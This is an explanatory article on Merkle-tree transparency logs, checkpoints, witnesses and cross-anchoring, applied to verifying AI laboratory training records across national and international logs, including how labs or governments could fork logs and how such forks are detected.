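# Federated and Nested Log Hierarchies for Laboratory, National and International AI Records

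## What a log, a checkpoint and a fork are

A transparency log is a list of records that only grows, and outsiders can check that nobody has altered or removed an old entry. The custodian, who runs the log, condenses the whole list into one short string, called a hash, which changes if any record changes. The method goes back to Ralph Merkle's 1979 doctoral thesis. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach turned it into a log in 2009, when they found an efficient way to prove that one log only adds records to another.

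The first large use of such logs followed a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates (signed statements that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website). The attackers issued false certificates in its name, including one for Google. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I* recounts how Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, all then at Google, responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

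States that agreed to limit AI development would have a related problem and less goodwill to help solve it. Each would keep records of what its laboratories do, and each would want proof that the other has not rewritten its records or shown different versions to different parties. Rewriting can be ruled out almost completely with few resources. Ruling out different versions takes more resources and is less complete, which causes most of the complications in linking logs across borders.

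Suppose there are three states, A, B and C. A and B are rivals, and C has an interest in both keeping their word. Each state has several AI laboratories, and each laboratory keeps a log of its training runs and its automated research, meaning research that AI systems do in place of people. A national body in each state runs a national aggregator, a log whose entries are short signed summaries of that state's laboratory logs. An international agency runs the root log, whose entries are signed summaries of the three aggregators.

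These logs hold hashes of the records, and the records themselves stay with the laboratory. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an Internet-Draft that is still in progress and not a standard, proposes the same division for producers who cannot publish what they log. In that design, the summaries reveal only the log's length and how often the producer signs a new summary. Even this could matter between rivals, who could estimate the number of runs from the length, but the design lets a custodian pad the log with reserved entries.

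### Eight records in a Merkle tree

Laboratory A1, in state A, has eight records, r1 to r8. Its custodian applies a hash function H to each record, producing h1 to h8. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody can in practice find two inputs that share an output. The custodian then hashes neighbouring pairs, so that h12 = H(h1, h2), and keeps pairing and hashing the results until a single hash, the root, remains.

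```
                        R8
                /                \
          h1234                    h5678
         /     \                  /     \
      h12       h34            h56       h78
     /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4        h5   h6   h7   h8
```

This is a Merkle tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the published specification for certificate logs, adds two rules. First, the custodian puts one byte in front of a record before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair, so that nobody can pass off an inner hash as a record. Second, when the number of records is not a power of two, the top split falls at the largest power of two below it. For six records, the split comes after the fourth, and the root is H(h1234, h56).

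An inspector from the agency holds R8 and wants to know whether r6 is in the log. The laboratory hands over r6 with the hashes h5, h78 and h1234. The inspector uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches R8.

```
h6     =  H(r6)
h56    =  H(h5, h6)
h5678  =  H(h56, h78)
R8     =  H(h1234, h5678)
```

If the last line gives the R8 that the inspector already had, then r6 is in the log, in sixth place. To get a different record through this calculation, the laboratory would need another input with the same hash. The three hashes are an inclusion proof. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so a log of a million records needs about twenty. The inspector sees r6 and nothing else of substance. (Since outsiders see the hashes, the laboratory should mix a random string into each record first, or a rival could guess at short, predictable records by hashing every likely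 version.)

Last month the log had six records, and the inspector kept its root, R6. A consistency proof lets the inspector check whether the laboratory has only added to the log since then. The proof from size six to size eight is again three hashes, h56, h78 and h1234, and the inspector uses them twice.

```
R6  =  H(h1234, h56)
R8  =  H(h1234, H(h56, h78))
```

Both results have to match the roots the inspector holds. The same h1234 and h56 go into both lines, and they fix the first six records. If the laboratory had changed r3 in the meantime, h1234 would be different, and no choice of hashes would produce both the old root and the new one. Laurie and colleagues give the maximum length of such a proof, in hashes, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of records, rounded up, plus one. For a million records that is 21 hashes, or under 700 bytes with the usual 32-byte hash.

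All of this depends on the inspector having kept R6. A reader with no saved roots has nothing to compare, and, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* points out, the custodian could recalculate the whole tree around a tampered record without anyone noticing. It also depends on H remaining secure. The 2019 tutorial notes that SHA-1, a reasonable hash function in 1995, was broken by 2017. Under the certificate specification a log cannot change its hash function. To replace it, the custodian has to freeze the log and start another, and an agreement meant to last decades should plan for that.

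### Checkpoints, and how a custodian forks a log

A custodian who announced R8 without signing it could deny it later, so custodians sign a statement called a checkpoint. TrustFabric's *Checkpoint format* (2025) specifies that a checkpoint contains an origin (a name that identifies the log), the number of entries and the root hash, followed by one or more signatures. The national aggregators and the root log in the example take in checkpoints of this kind.

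Under the specification *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a custodian must never sign a checkpoint that is inconsistent with any it signed before. Two checkpoints are inconsistent if no consistency proof can connect them. The mathematics does not enforce this rule, because whoever holds the key can sign anything.

Suppose r7 is a training run above the agreed limit. An agency inspector has seen the run at the data centre and will expect to find it in the log, but the national body in state A does not know about it. Laboratory A1 builds two versions of its log with the same first six records. The seventh record is r7 in one version and r7′, a small and harmless run, in the other. The laboratory signs a checkpoint of size eight for each version, then sends the agency the checkpoint for the version with r7 and the national body the checkpoint for the version with r7′.

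| | Agency inspector | State A's national body |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh entry | h7, the large run | h7′, a small run |
| Root at size six | R6 | R6 |
| Proof from size six to eight | h56, h78, h1234 | h56, h78′, h1234 |
| Signed root at size eight | R8 | R8′ |

A fork is two versions of the same log, shown to different readers, where neither version is a continuation of the other. Some writers call it a split view or equivocation.

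All of the inspector's checks pass. The signature is genuine, the inclusion proof for r6 works, and the consistency proof works because R6 is computed from h1234 and h56, and R8 from those two and h78. The inspector could even fetch all eight hashes, rebuild the entire tree and arrive at R8. The national body's checks also pass, with h78′ in place of h78 and R8′ in place of R8. Each check only compares things that one reader got from the same custodian, and the custodian has kept each reader's version consistent, so more checking by either reader alone will not help. Laurie and colleagues accept that, because a custodian can get round the audits in this way, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party unless some further mechanism is in place.

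After forking its log, the laboratory must keep track of which reader has which version for as long as the log runs. Each reader will demand that every later checkpoint extend the one it has, so the two versions can never merge. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* gives this as the main reason to expect eventual detection, since one slip, or one comparison between readers at any later date, exposes the fork. The readers then hold two signed checkpoints with the same origin, the same size and different roots, and anyone with the laboratory's public key can verify them. The laboratory can disown them only by claiming that somebody stole its key, which a government might well do.

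If the two readers hold checkpoints of different sizes, say eight and nine, they cannot tell whether the log has forked by comparing them directly. But a reader with all nine hashes can calculate the root of the first eight and compare it with the other reader's root. This requires only the hashes, so the readers can prove a fork to a third party without disclosing any record.

### Gossip, witnesses, monitors and anchoring

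Gossip is any exchange of checkpoints that lets readers discover they hold different versions of a log. According to the Certificate Transparency project's guide, readers need gossip to check whether their views agree with everyone else's, because a proof only shows that a reader's view agrees with that reader's past views. The certificate specification also mentions gossip, but leaves it undefined as an active area of research. Gossip between rival states is harder still, because inspectors may not be free to talk or may have no channel for it.

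A witness makes the comparison routine by signing a checkpoint only after checking that it continues the last one it signed for that log. transparency.dev's *Witness* (2025), a software package that does this, keeps one checkpoint per log and countersigns a new one if the accompanying consistency proof holds. It may have to take its first checkpoint on trust. Suppose laboratory A1 sends both of its checkpoints to one witness, which signs R8. When R8′ arrives, also of size eight, the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* has the witness check that the two roots are identical. They differ, so the witness refuses to sign. If both readers require that witness's signature, one of them never gets a checkpoint it will accept.

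According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, a witness that signs a checkpoint states that, as of a given time, the largest consistent checkpoint it has observed for that log has the signed root hash. In a mailing-list discussion, Sigsum (2022), a project that builds logs for software signatures, explained that a witness's signature does not mean that there are no split views, only that none reached that witness. If two witnesses never compare what they have seen, a custodian can show each a different version of the log. Who runs the witnesses also matters. Mih does not count one operated by the log's own producer as a witness and calls it a replica.

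Unlike a witness, a monitor reads the entries. Laurie and colleagues require it to inspect every new entry in every log it watches, and transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains why a search service is not a substitute. A custodian cannot prove that a search returned every match, so a monitor relying on one could miss the entry that mattered. In the example, however, the entries are hashes. A monitor from state B can keep a full copy of them, count them and recalculate every root, but it cannot learn what an entry stands for unless the laboratory produces the record. Full monitoring therefore requires a legal right to demand records, which no log design supplies.

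Anchoring means entering one log's checkpoint as a record in another log. When A's aggregator enters laboratory A1's checkpoint, every reader of the aggregator finds the same R8 there, unless somebody has forked the aggregator as well. Mih distinguishes anchoring from witnessing. A service that only registers a checkpoint attests that it existed at a certain time, and only a service that also compares it with the previous checkpoint attests to continuity. An aggregator that entered both R8 and R8′ without comparing them would preserve the evidence of the fork but raise no alarm, so someone would still have to compare the two to find it.

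Sigsum's design notes *2021 08 31 checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) consider an attacker who controls too few witnesses to fork the log but does control the parties that a monitor talks to. This attacker can still delay the monitor, so that a bad entry goes unseen for a long time. Mih addresses this with a declared maximum interval between checkpoints, which lets a witness notice when one is missing.

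### What a log leaves open

If nobody forks any log and every check succeeds, readers know that nobody has altered, reordered or removed the laboratory's entries, and that each entry existed by the time of the first witnessed checkpoint that covers it. They do not know whether the laboratory entered every record or whether the records are true.

Witnessing a log does not make its records true. Mih describes a perfectly witnessed log of false records as "a perfectly witnessed set of false records". If laboratory A1 records a tenth of the computing power it used, and shows everyone the same entry, the log will preserve the false figure. Laboratories can also backdate records between checkpoints. One that publishes a checkpoint each week can write the whole week's records on the last day. Mih sets the window for backdating at the declared interval between checkpoints plus the witness's delay,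 and asks producers to enter each record when they make it.

No log can prove that it is complete, because its custodian may keep a second set of records. Certificate Transparency addresses this by letting browsers reject certificates without proof of logging, which makes an unlogged certificate of little use to an attacker. Educated Guesswork stresses that without this refusal nothing would oblige issuers to publish. A trained AI model, by contrast, works equally well whether or not anyone logged the training. To force logging, an AI agreement would need a similar refusal, perhaps by data centres that will not start a large job without an inclusion proof, or else inspections and intelligence that find unlogged runs.

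### Two cheaters and two arrangements

A laboratory may deceive its own government. In this case, state A intends to keep the agreement and runs its aggregator honestly, but laboratory A1 hides a run from both the state and the agency. Alternatively, a government may cheat together with its laboratories, in which case the same people control the laboratory logs and the national aggregator and can sign whatever they like with both. Checks inside state A can catch a laboratory that deceives its government, but only someone outside A can catch a government that colludes with its laboratories.

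A colluding government that controls all the records may not need to fork, because it can write a single false history and show it to everyone. Forking is useful when readers know different things. For example, if B's satellites have spotted a data centre and C has no satellites, an account that satisfies C would alarm B. Forking also helps a state that wants to keep two histories going until it learns which sites the inspectors will visit. Linked logs are good at catching forks, but forking is only one of several ways to cheat.

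In a nested hierarchy, each log below the root is anchored in a log at the level above. Someone in state B who holds only a checkpoint of the root log can verify a record from laboratory A1 with three inclusion proofs, which show that the record is in the laboratory's log, the laboratory's checkpoint is in state A's aggregator, and the aggregator's checkpoint is in the root log. The root log's signed checkpoint therefore covers everything beneath it, though how much protection this gives depends on which custodian stays honest.

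In a federated arrangement, separate parties run logs under common rules, and no log ranks above the others. Certificate logs work this way. States A, B and C would each run an aggregator and could record one another's checkpoints, which is called cross-anchoring when two states do it for each other. The states would not have to agree on a central agency or worry about who influences it, but a reader who wants a complete view would have to collect a checkpoint from every state.

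## Stacked logs: who must be honest when lab logs feed national and international ones

### The proof a reader receives

An inspector from state B holds the root log's latest checkpoint and wants to know whether record r6 is in laboratory A1's log. State A gives the inspector the record, two checkpoints and three lists of hashes.

```
r6               + list 1  ->  root hash in A1's checkpoint
A1's checkpoint  + list 2  ->  root hash in the aggregator's checkpoint
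the aggregator's
  checkpoint     + list 3  ->  root hash in the root log's checkpoint
```

Each line is an ordinary inclusion proof. The inspector uses r6 and list 1 to recompute the root hash in A1's checkpoint. That checkpoint is an entry in A's aggregator, so the inspector repeats the step with list 2. Repeating it one level up with list 3 leads to the root log checkpoint, which the inspector already has.

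Suppose A1's log has 2^30 records (about a billion), the aggregator's has 2^20 laboratory checkpoints (about a million) and the root log has 2^16 national ones (65,536). The three inclusion proofs then contain 30, 20 and 16 hashes, 66 in all, or about 2.1 kB at 32 bytes each. A1's log alone would need 30, so the two upper levels add a little over a kilobyte. If three states each sent a checkpoint every hour, the root log would take two and a half years to reach 65,536 entries, and each doubling after that would add one hash. A custodian can choose to serve only hashes that never change as the log grows, which are easier to store and copy. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, this can double the length of an inclusion proof, which would bring the total to at most 132 hashes, or 4.2 kB.

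Signatures take up more room than the hashes. *tlog checkpoint*, the checkpoint specification, recommends ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, lists three such signatures as 7,260 bytes and three in the stronger ML-DSA-65 as 9,927 bytes. With one signature per checkpoint, the whole proof is still small, at about 9.4 kB with ML-DSA-44 or 12 kB with ML-DSA-65.

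The two lower signatures are needed even though the root log's hash covers everything beneath it. Suppose the laboratory and the agency are dishonest and only A's national body is honest. The agency could enter an invented aggregator checkpoint in the root log, with any laboratory checkpoint it liked underneath, and all 66 hashes would verify. Only the missing signature of the national body would reveal the forgery. The laboratory's signature helps assign blame correctly. In *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, Hof and Carle (2017) designed a log for Debian Linux updates in which the custodian enters each checkpoint in a second log run by another operator. They note that the second operator cannot frame the first, because the first signs its own checkpoints.

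Other designs also put trees inside trees, but one operator usually runs all of them. In *Merkle2*, Hu, Hooshmand and colleagues attach a lookup tree to every node of a chronological tree, so that users can check their entries less often. In *The Super-Tree*, Zatona describes a log whose operator closes each tree after a day or 100,000 entries and enters its root in a second tree that never closes. These designs save storage or time without adding a second custodian.

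Zatona's post also contains a mistake that would be dangerous in a treaty. Each receipt in the system includes a consistency proof from the time the upper tree had one entry. Zatona argues that if two people's receipts both pass this check, nobody can have rewritten the log between them, and the two people need not even talk to each other. But two versions of the tree can share a first entry and differ in every later one. In the eight-record example, R8 and R8′ both extend R6, and neither extends the other. The mistake is easy to make because extension is transitive, so if size 50 extends size 1 and size 100 extends size 50, then size 100 extends size 1.

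Hof and Carle's system has two logs and two operators. The closest to three levels is *b_verify*, which Aspegren (2018) built for a master's thesis at MIT. Participants keep their own logs, and an untrusted server gathers the latest statement from each into one tree and writes the tree's root to Bitcoin's public ledger. Neither work considers a laboratory, a government and an agency that might each be dishonest. The three-custodian argument below is an inference from their results and from how Merkle trees work, not a published theorem.

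### A laboratory that forks its log alone

Laboratory A1 forks its log again, but this time it wants to show B checkpoint R8, with the large run, and C checkpoint R8′, with the harmless one. State A's national body and the agency are both honest, and each shows all readers the same log. Both inspectors insist on the full path to the root log. A1 therefore has to get both checkpoints into A's aggregator, because an inspector whose checkpoint is missing there would never receive list 2.

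Whether A1 succeeds depends on how the national body has set up the aggregator. Any parent log, one that takes in the checkpoints of other logs (its children), can be set up in the same three ways.

| Parent log | Rule for new checkpoints | What happens to R8′ after R8 |
|---|---|---|
| Record-all log | The custodian enters whatever arrives | It goes in next to R8 |
| Checking log | The custodian first demands a consistency proof from the child's last checkpoint | The custodian refuses it |
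| One-slot log | Each child has one place, with one value per period | It can go in only in a later period |

#### Record-all logs

With a record-all aggregator, both inspectors receive valid proofs. B's path runs from r7 through R8 and C's from r7′ through R8′. Both paths pass through the same aggregator and end at the same root log checkpoint, so B's and C's root checkpoints will match if they compare them. Hof and Carle describe this problem for two logs. A reader can confirm that the child's custodian entered in the parent log the same version it showed the reader, but cannot know that it entered no other version. Finding out requires reading every entry in the parent, which Hof and Carle assign to a monitor.

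Their monitor keeps a full copy of the child log, so it can calculate the root at any size. It then finds every child checkpoint in the parent log, verifies the signature, recalculates the root at that size and compares it with the root in the checkpoint. This would not strain a laboratory's auditors, since a million laboratory checkpoints with ML-DSA-44 signatures take up about 2.6 GB and the hashes of a billion records take up 34 GB. Access is harder, because state A has to let B's monitor download all of this data.

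A monitor without the full copy can still compare checkpoints. Two signed checkpoints of the same size with different roots are conclusive on their own, but if the sizes differ, the monitor has to ask A1 for a consistency proof or for the hashes. A valid proof clears the laboratory, but a missing one is harder to interpret, because servers do fail and an outsider without the hashes cannot show that no valid proof exists. Mih requires a witness to treat a failed continuity check as evidence of tampering and never as an error to retry. An agreement would also have to set a deadline for the proof and count a missed deadline as a violation.

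A careful cheat could avoid ever producing a conclusive pair, for example by signing one branch only at even sizes and the other only at odd sizes. The agreement could prevent this by fixing the sizes in advance. If every laboratory had to pad its log with dummy entries to exactly one million new entries a day, any two branches would have checkpoints of equal size every evening, and a single pair of these would prove the cheating.

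#### Checking logs

*tlog witness*, the specification for witnesses, shows how a checking aggregator could work. The submitter states the size of the last checkpoint the witness signed for this log and attaches a consistency proof from that size to the size of the new checkpoint. If the stated size is wrong, the witness replies with an error code and the correct size, so an honest submitter who has lost track can try again.

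If A's national body followed this procedure, it would refuse R8′, just as a witness that had signed R8 would. It would also refuse R9′, a later checkpoint on the same branch, because no consistency proof leads from R8 to R9′. C's inspector would never get list 2, and the fork would fail the day A1 tried it.

Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023), in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, analysed a custodian that behaves in almost the same way. In their scheme, several trustees share a decryption key and may use it only for requests recorded in a log. Each trustee stores the last root it saw, and helps with a decryption only after checking that the request is in a newer root and that the newer root extends the stored one. They used ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols automatically, and modelled the Merkle tree itself instead of treating the log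 as a trusted list. They set out to prove that if somebody's secret is revealed, the owner can find the decryption request in the log, provided that the owner can access the log and its proofs are valid. This property holds only if the trustees behave correctly, and a checking aggregator likewise depends on its custodian.

Readers cannot tell whether the national body, as custodian, ran the consistency check on R8 before entering it, because the 66 hashes look the same either way. The body could fix this by publishing the consistency proof next to each entry, so that anyone could repeat the check.

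A custodian who refuses R8′ should keep it rather than just return an error, because A1 signed it and together with R8 it proves the fork. A laboratory that restores its log from last night's backup and carries on from there will also fail the check, without any intent to deceive, so the agreement would need a procedure for closing a damaged log and opening a successor.

#### One-slot logs

In Aspegren's system, the hash of a participant's public key determines where the server's tree stores that participant's latest statement. Each new statement replaces the old one there. The server can therefore also prove that a place is empty, so an aggregator using this design could prove that a laboratory has never sent a checkpoint. Aspegren's prototype could handle a million logs and 1,112 new statements a second, far more than any country's laboratories would need.

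Since the position is fixed, one root cannot contain two values for the same laboratory. *ClaimChain* (2017), a design for distributing encryption keys among people who message each other, proves this. Within one block, an owner cannot show two readers different values under the same label unless somebody finds two inputs with the same hash. This helps only if readers know which label to look for. The agreement would have to list the laboratories and their labels; otherwise, state A could enter A1 under two names.

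In *Catena*, Tomescu and Devadas get the same effect from Bitcoin. Each new statement in a Catena log spends a coin that the previous statement created, and Bitcoin's rules prevent anyone from spending a coin twice. A reader who finds a statement in the ledger therefore knows that it has no rival. Earlier schemes used Bitcoin as a record-all log, in which somebody could add a rival statement anywhere, so a careful reader had to download the whole ledger, almost 90 GB in November 2016. Catena uses it as a one-slot log, and its readers needed about 35 MB, plus some 600 bytes for each statement.

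A1 can still cheat a one-slot aggregator by alternating between two branches. It could submit R8 at ten o'clock, R8′ at eleven, an extension of R8 at noon and an extension of R8′ at one. If B's inspector receives proofs only from the even hours and C's only from the odd ones, each sees a log that grows properly.

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), on records of automated AI workflows, warns that two commitments can have properly increasing sequence numbers and still contradict each other. Its proposed registry therefore also requires each commitment to name its predecessor, and rejects any that does not extend the recorder's latest one. The registry accepts only one commitment per task and input, so it would reject a second attempt at the same task. A laboratory that restarted a crashed training run would therefore have to give each attempt its own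 identifier.

If the aggregator does not check continuity, a reader can do so by following A1's slot through every period. With ten laboratories and three states, and slots at both levels, that takes about 37 hashes a period: up to 31 for the consistency proof in A1's log, about four for A1's place in the aggregator and two for A's place in the root log. At one period an hour, the hashes take up roughly 10 MB a year and the ML-DSA-44 signatures another 64 MB. Any government could handle that much data, but an inspector who visits once a year and checks only that day would miss a break in continuity during the other periods.

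One-slot trees also need an ordinary log above them. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, a lookup tree makes values easy to find, but a proof that nobody has removed anything is as long as the tree. One design in the survey therefore records the lookup tree's successive roots in a third tree. *VCT* (2026), a system for proving what was said in conversations with AI models, has the same difficulty because a new hash replaces the old one when a user continues a conversation, so the usual consistency proofs do not apply. In the hierarchy, the root log could record the successive roots.

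### A government that controls both lower logs

Now suppose A's government is the one cheating. It runs the aggregator and tells A1 what to sign, so the agency is the only one of the three custodians still honest. Nobody can count on the national body to refuse R8′, whatever kind of log it claims to run.

The government could fork the aggregator along with the laboratory's log, and enter R8 in one version and R8′ in the other. If the root log is a checking log, the fork fails because the agency accepts one version and refuses the other, and C's inspector never receives list 3. If the root log is a record-all log, the agency records both versions, and somebody has to read it to find them.

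But the government has a simpler method that works even against a root log that checks consistency. It enters R8 and R8′ in the same aggregator, say as entries 101 and 102. The aggregator has only grown, so its next checkpoint passes the agency's consistency check. B's path runs through entry 101 and C's through entry 102, and both end at the same root log checkpoint. The fork succeeds even though the agency has kept a single log and made every required check.

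So an honest root log ensures that evidence of a fork two levels down exists, but does not expose the fork by itself. B's proof ties R8 to the root log, and C's proof ties R8′ to it. Since the agency shows everybody the same root log, the later of the two root checkpoints covers both. Unless somebody has broken the hash function, two contradictory checkpoints signed by A1 now lie beneath one root hash, where the government cannot remove them. If either inspector is instead missing part of the path, that inspector knows something is wrong.

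One honest custodian is enough to expose a fork below it only if it shows everybody the same log and every reader insists on a path that runs through that log. In addition, either somebody must compare the checkpoints of the log that may have forked, or the structure of the logs must rule out a second version. If the honest custodian is the agency and the forked log belongs to a laboratory, checking the national aggregator does not satisfy this last condition.

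The agency could do the comparison itself if it demanded, with each national checkpoint, every new laboratory checkpoint and a consistency proof for each. A proof for a log of a billion records has at most 31 hashes, so ten laboratories reporting every hour would send the agency about 240 kB of proofs a day. Entries 101 and 102 would then fail the check immediately. Governments may object that the agency would learn how many laboratories they have and how long each log is, though padding would hide the lengths.

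Alternatively, B could run a monitor that reads the aggregator's entries. A dishonest national body might use the delaying attack that Sigsum described to keep this monitor from seeing entry 102. The attack would leave no misbehaviour to prove. The proposed remedy was a checkpoint timestamp that witnesses would roughly verify. An honest root log also helps, because the monitor can get the size of the aggregator's latest checkpoint from the agency and demand every entry up to that size.

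The agency could also prove that its own answer is current. In Cheval and colleagues' design, trustees have the second task of signing any random number that someone sends them, together with the last root they saw. The signature must be recent, because an old one could not contain a number the monitor has just chosen.

The third solution is to use one-slot logs at both upper levels. Each root log checkpoint then allows only one aggregator root per state and one checkpoint per laboratory in each period, so the two branches can no longer both appear under the same checkpoint. But the government could still alternate between them from hour to hour, so the agency or a reader would have to check that each period's value extends the previous one.

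Adding more national levels, such as a log for each ministry, would not protect B any better, since the same government would control them all. Hof and Carle came to a similar conclusion about running two logs for Debian. The same group would operate both, so they thought it prudent to assume that an attacker who compromised one would also compromise the other. Protection depends on the number of independent custodians, and a state's own aggregator does not add one that a rival has reason to trust.

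Hof and Carle allow some readers to skip the second log, because a dishonest custodian cannot tell which readers will check it, so those who do also protect the rest. This works for Debian because it has many anonymous users. A treaty log would have a few dozen readers whom the custodian knows by name, and a dishonest government that learned that C's inspectors usually stop at the national checkpoint would lie to them. Every reader therefore has to demand the whole path each time.

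If the agency is dishonest as well, the three custodians can prepare one complete set of logs for B and another for C. Every hash and signature in both sets will be correct, so checks along the path won't reveal the deception. Hof and Carle state that their system offers no security if both of its logs collude. Tomescu and Devadas cite the general result that, without trusted parties who stay online, nothing can prevent custodians from showing different histories to different readers. Hu and colleagues guarantee detection only for users who can reach at least one honest auditor. An agreement between rivals therefore needs somebody outside the path to keep a copy of the root log's checkpoints, whether independent witnesses or the other states in their own logs.

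### How the delays add up

A record has a full proof only once the laboratory, the national body and the agency have each signed a new checkpoint, in that order. If the laboratory signs every ten minutes, the national body every hour and the agency once a day, the longest wait is 25 hours and 10 minutes, when a record just misses a signing at each level. The average wait is about half that if the schedules are unrelated.

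For example, suppose the agency signs at midnight, the national body at one minute past every hour, and A1 at two minutes past every hour and every ten minutes after that. A record that A1 enters just after 22:52 goes into the laboratory checkpoint of 23:02. This is a minute too late for the national checkpoint of 23:01, so the record goes into the one at 00:01, which is a minute too late for the agency's midnight checkpoint. The record therefore reaches the root log at midnight the next night, 25 hours and 8 minutes after A1 entered it.

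Most of this delay comes from the slowest level. If A1 signed every minute instead of every ten, the worst case would shrink by only nine minutes, but if the agency signed every hour it would fall to 2 hours and 10 minutes. The custodians can also shorten the delay without signing more often. If each signs just before the one above it, no record waits much longer than a day. An hourly root log would take up very little extra space, so the main argument for a daily one is that the agency might want people present whenever it uses its signing key.

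For comparison, a Catena log can add one statement every ten minutes, and its readers wait at least an hour before accepting it. Hu and colleagues say that users of existing transparency logs often wait an hour or more for an update to take effect, which they consider far too slow for ordinary web services. A day's delay matters little for a training run that lasts weeks, but more for automated research, where thousands of short jobs may start and finish before the agency signs anything.

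Records are less protected during the delay. Mih says that entries after the last witnessed checkpoint are no better protected than those in a log without witnesses. For an inspector from B, who trusts only the agency, this applies to everything that no root log checkpoint yet covers. A government that controls both lower logs therefore has up to about 25 hours to write records late, rewrite them, or keep two versions and choose between them. *Threshold Choice* calls such a gap an equivocation window.

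An inspector on site may want to see a record from that morning, before anyone can provide its full path. The inspector can keep A1's signed checkpoint and, once the agency has signed, demand a consistency proof from that checkpoint to one that the root log covers. A1 cannot produce this proof if it showed the inspector a branch that it never submitted.

The agency can also use the delay when it chooses where to inspect. On the schedule above, the midnight checkpoint covers everything A1 entered before 22:52. If the agency waits until nine the next morning to name a site, state A has already committed to one account of the previous day, except for the last 68 minutes, without knowing where the inspectors would go. If the agency names the site the afternoon before, state A has until late that evening to decide which version to submit.

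## Writing each state's checkpoints into its rivals' logs

Three states that cannot agree on a common agency can still link their logs if each records the others' checkpoints in its own. There is no root log, and each state relies on a copy it keeps itself. Maniatis and Baker (2002) developed this method in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* for computer services whose operators do not trust one another. In their opening example, an accountant writes a report from a company's documents and later has to prove which documents she received, when the company may have erased its records or gone out of business.

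### What two states exchange

Every service in the scheme keeps what Maniatis and Baker call a secure timeline. At each step, it hashes together the step number, the previous running hash and a hash of its current state.

```
T(i+1)  =  h( i+1,  T(i),  hash of the state at step i+1 )
```

Each running hash depends on all earlier states and their order, so a signed running hash serves as a checkpoint. At chosen steps, such as every hundredth, each service sends its latest checkpoint to all the others. When state A sends a checkpoint to state B, the exchange has three stages.

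1. A sends its signed checkpoint for step i, with a proof that it continues the last checkpoint B holds from A. (In a Merkle tree log, a consistency proof would serve.)
2. B checks the signature and the proof, and files both in an archive of foreign checkpoints. The archive has a hash of its own, which B feeds into its next checkpoint, for step j.
3. B returns a receipt made up of three proofs. The first shows that B's log up to step j−1 continues the last checkpoint A holds from B. The second shows that A's checkpoint is in the newest version of B's archive. The third shows that the hash of this version went into B's checkpoint for step j.

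A checks the receipt and keeps it. Without the third proof, B could file A's checkpoint in an archive that nothing else depends on, and delete it later without a trace. The second proof has to rule out an archive that B prepared in advance. Maniatis and Baker do this by filling the empty places beneath each new entry with B's previous checkpoint, so nobody can have computed the entry's hash before that checkpoint existed.

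Both states can now prove that everything in A's log up to step i came before everything in B's log from step j onward. To alter an entry from before step i, A would have to find different entries with the same hash, or disown a checkpoint that it signed and B has filed. To remove A's checkpoint from its log, B would have to change its own checkpoint for step j and every later one.

### Dating a rival's record by one's own log

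A can use these archives to place an event from B's log on its own timeline without trusting B's clock. Maniatis and Baker work through an example with an event at B's step 2.

```
A's steps    1     2     3     4     5     6     7
              \                     ^
               v                   /
B's steps       1        2        3
```

A first looks for the last receipt that B sent at or before B's step 2. This receipt shows that A's checkpoint for step 1 went into B's checkpoint for step 1, so A's step 1 came before B's step 1. A then looks for the first checkpoint that B sent after step 2. This is the checkpoint for B's step 3, which A filed at its own step 5, so B's step 3 came no later than A's step 5. The proof that arrived with it runs from B's step 1 to step 3 and includes step 2. B therefore made any step 2 entries after A's step 1 and by A's step 5. A cannot narrow this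 range because it has no reason to believe that B signs at regular intervals.

Suppose that A and B adopt a new limit on training runs at A's step 7, and that B claims an exemption for a run it registered at its step 2, before the limit took effect. A can confirm from its own archives that the registration came first. If the limit had come at A's step 3, the archives could not show which came first, because step 3 lies inside the interval in which they place B's step 2.

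The length of the interval depends on how often the states exchange checkpoints. If each sends one to the other every ten minutes, the last exchange before a record and the first one after it are at most about 20 minutes apart. With daily exchanges, the interval can reach two days. The interval shows only when the run was logged, not when it took place.

A sometimes needs B's cooperation to find the date. Maniatis and Baker's prototype skips steps to keep proofs short. A proof from step 17 to step 21, for example, passes through 18 and 20 but not 19, so A can place step 19 only if B supplies a more detailed proof. Merkle tree logs have the same limitation. If A holds B's checkpoints for 500 and 620 entries, it knows that B added record 560 in between, but it needs an inclusion proof from B to know what record 560 is.

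Once A has the proof, it no longer needs B. Maniatis and Baker wanted proofs to survive the service that issued them, which matters here because a state may leave an agreement or destroy its log. An inspector who has kept a record and the hashes linking it to one of B's checkpoints can still use A's log or C's to show when B entered the record. But the archives hold only checkpoints and proofs, so if nobody collected the record and its hashes while B was cooperating, A cannot recover them later.

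### A state that keeps two branches

According to Maniatis and Baker, their method never proves a false ordering, but it cannot prove every true one because logs can fork. In their example, B keeps a single log up to step 2 and then splits it into two branches, showing A steps 3, 4 and so on, and C steps 3′, 4′ and so on. An event N is at step 4 of A's branch and nowhere in C's. N might be a training run that B declares to A as an agreed exception and hides from C, which never agreed to the exception.

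```
                  3 ----- 4 (with N) ----- ...    A files these
                /
B's log  1 --- 2
                \
                  3' ---- 4' ------------- ...    C files these
```

B sends A a valid proof that checkpoint 3 continues checkpoint 2, and sends C a valid proof that checkpoint 3′ continues checkpoint 2, so all the checks succeed. A and C each archive what they receive, add it to their own logs and return receipts. Nothing in the exchange so far requires either of them to look at the other's archive.

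Some of the evidence survives this attack. If A and C exchange checkpoints with each other, the orderings between their two logs hold whatever B does. A's dating of N is also correct, because B did enter N in the branch that A holds. Maniatis and Baker state that B can make orderings involving its own log inconclusive, but cannot reverse them. But C can no longer date N, even if A tells it about N, because N is not in the branch that C holds.

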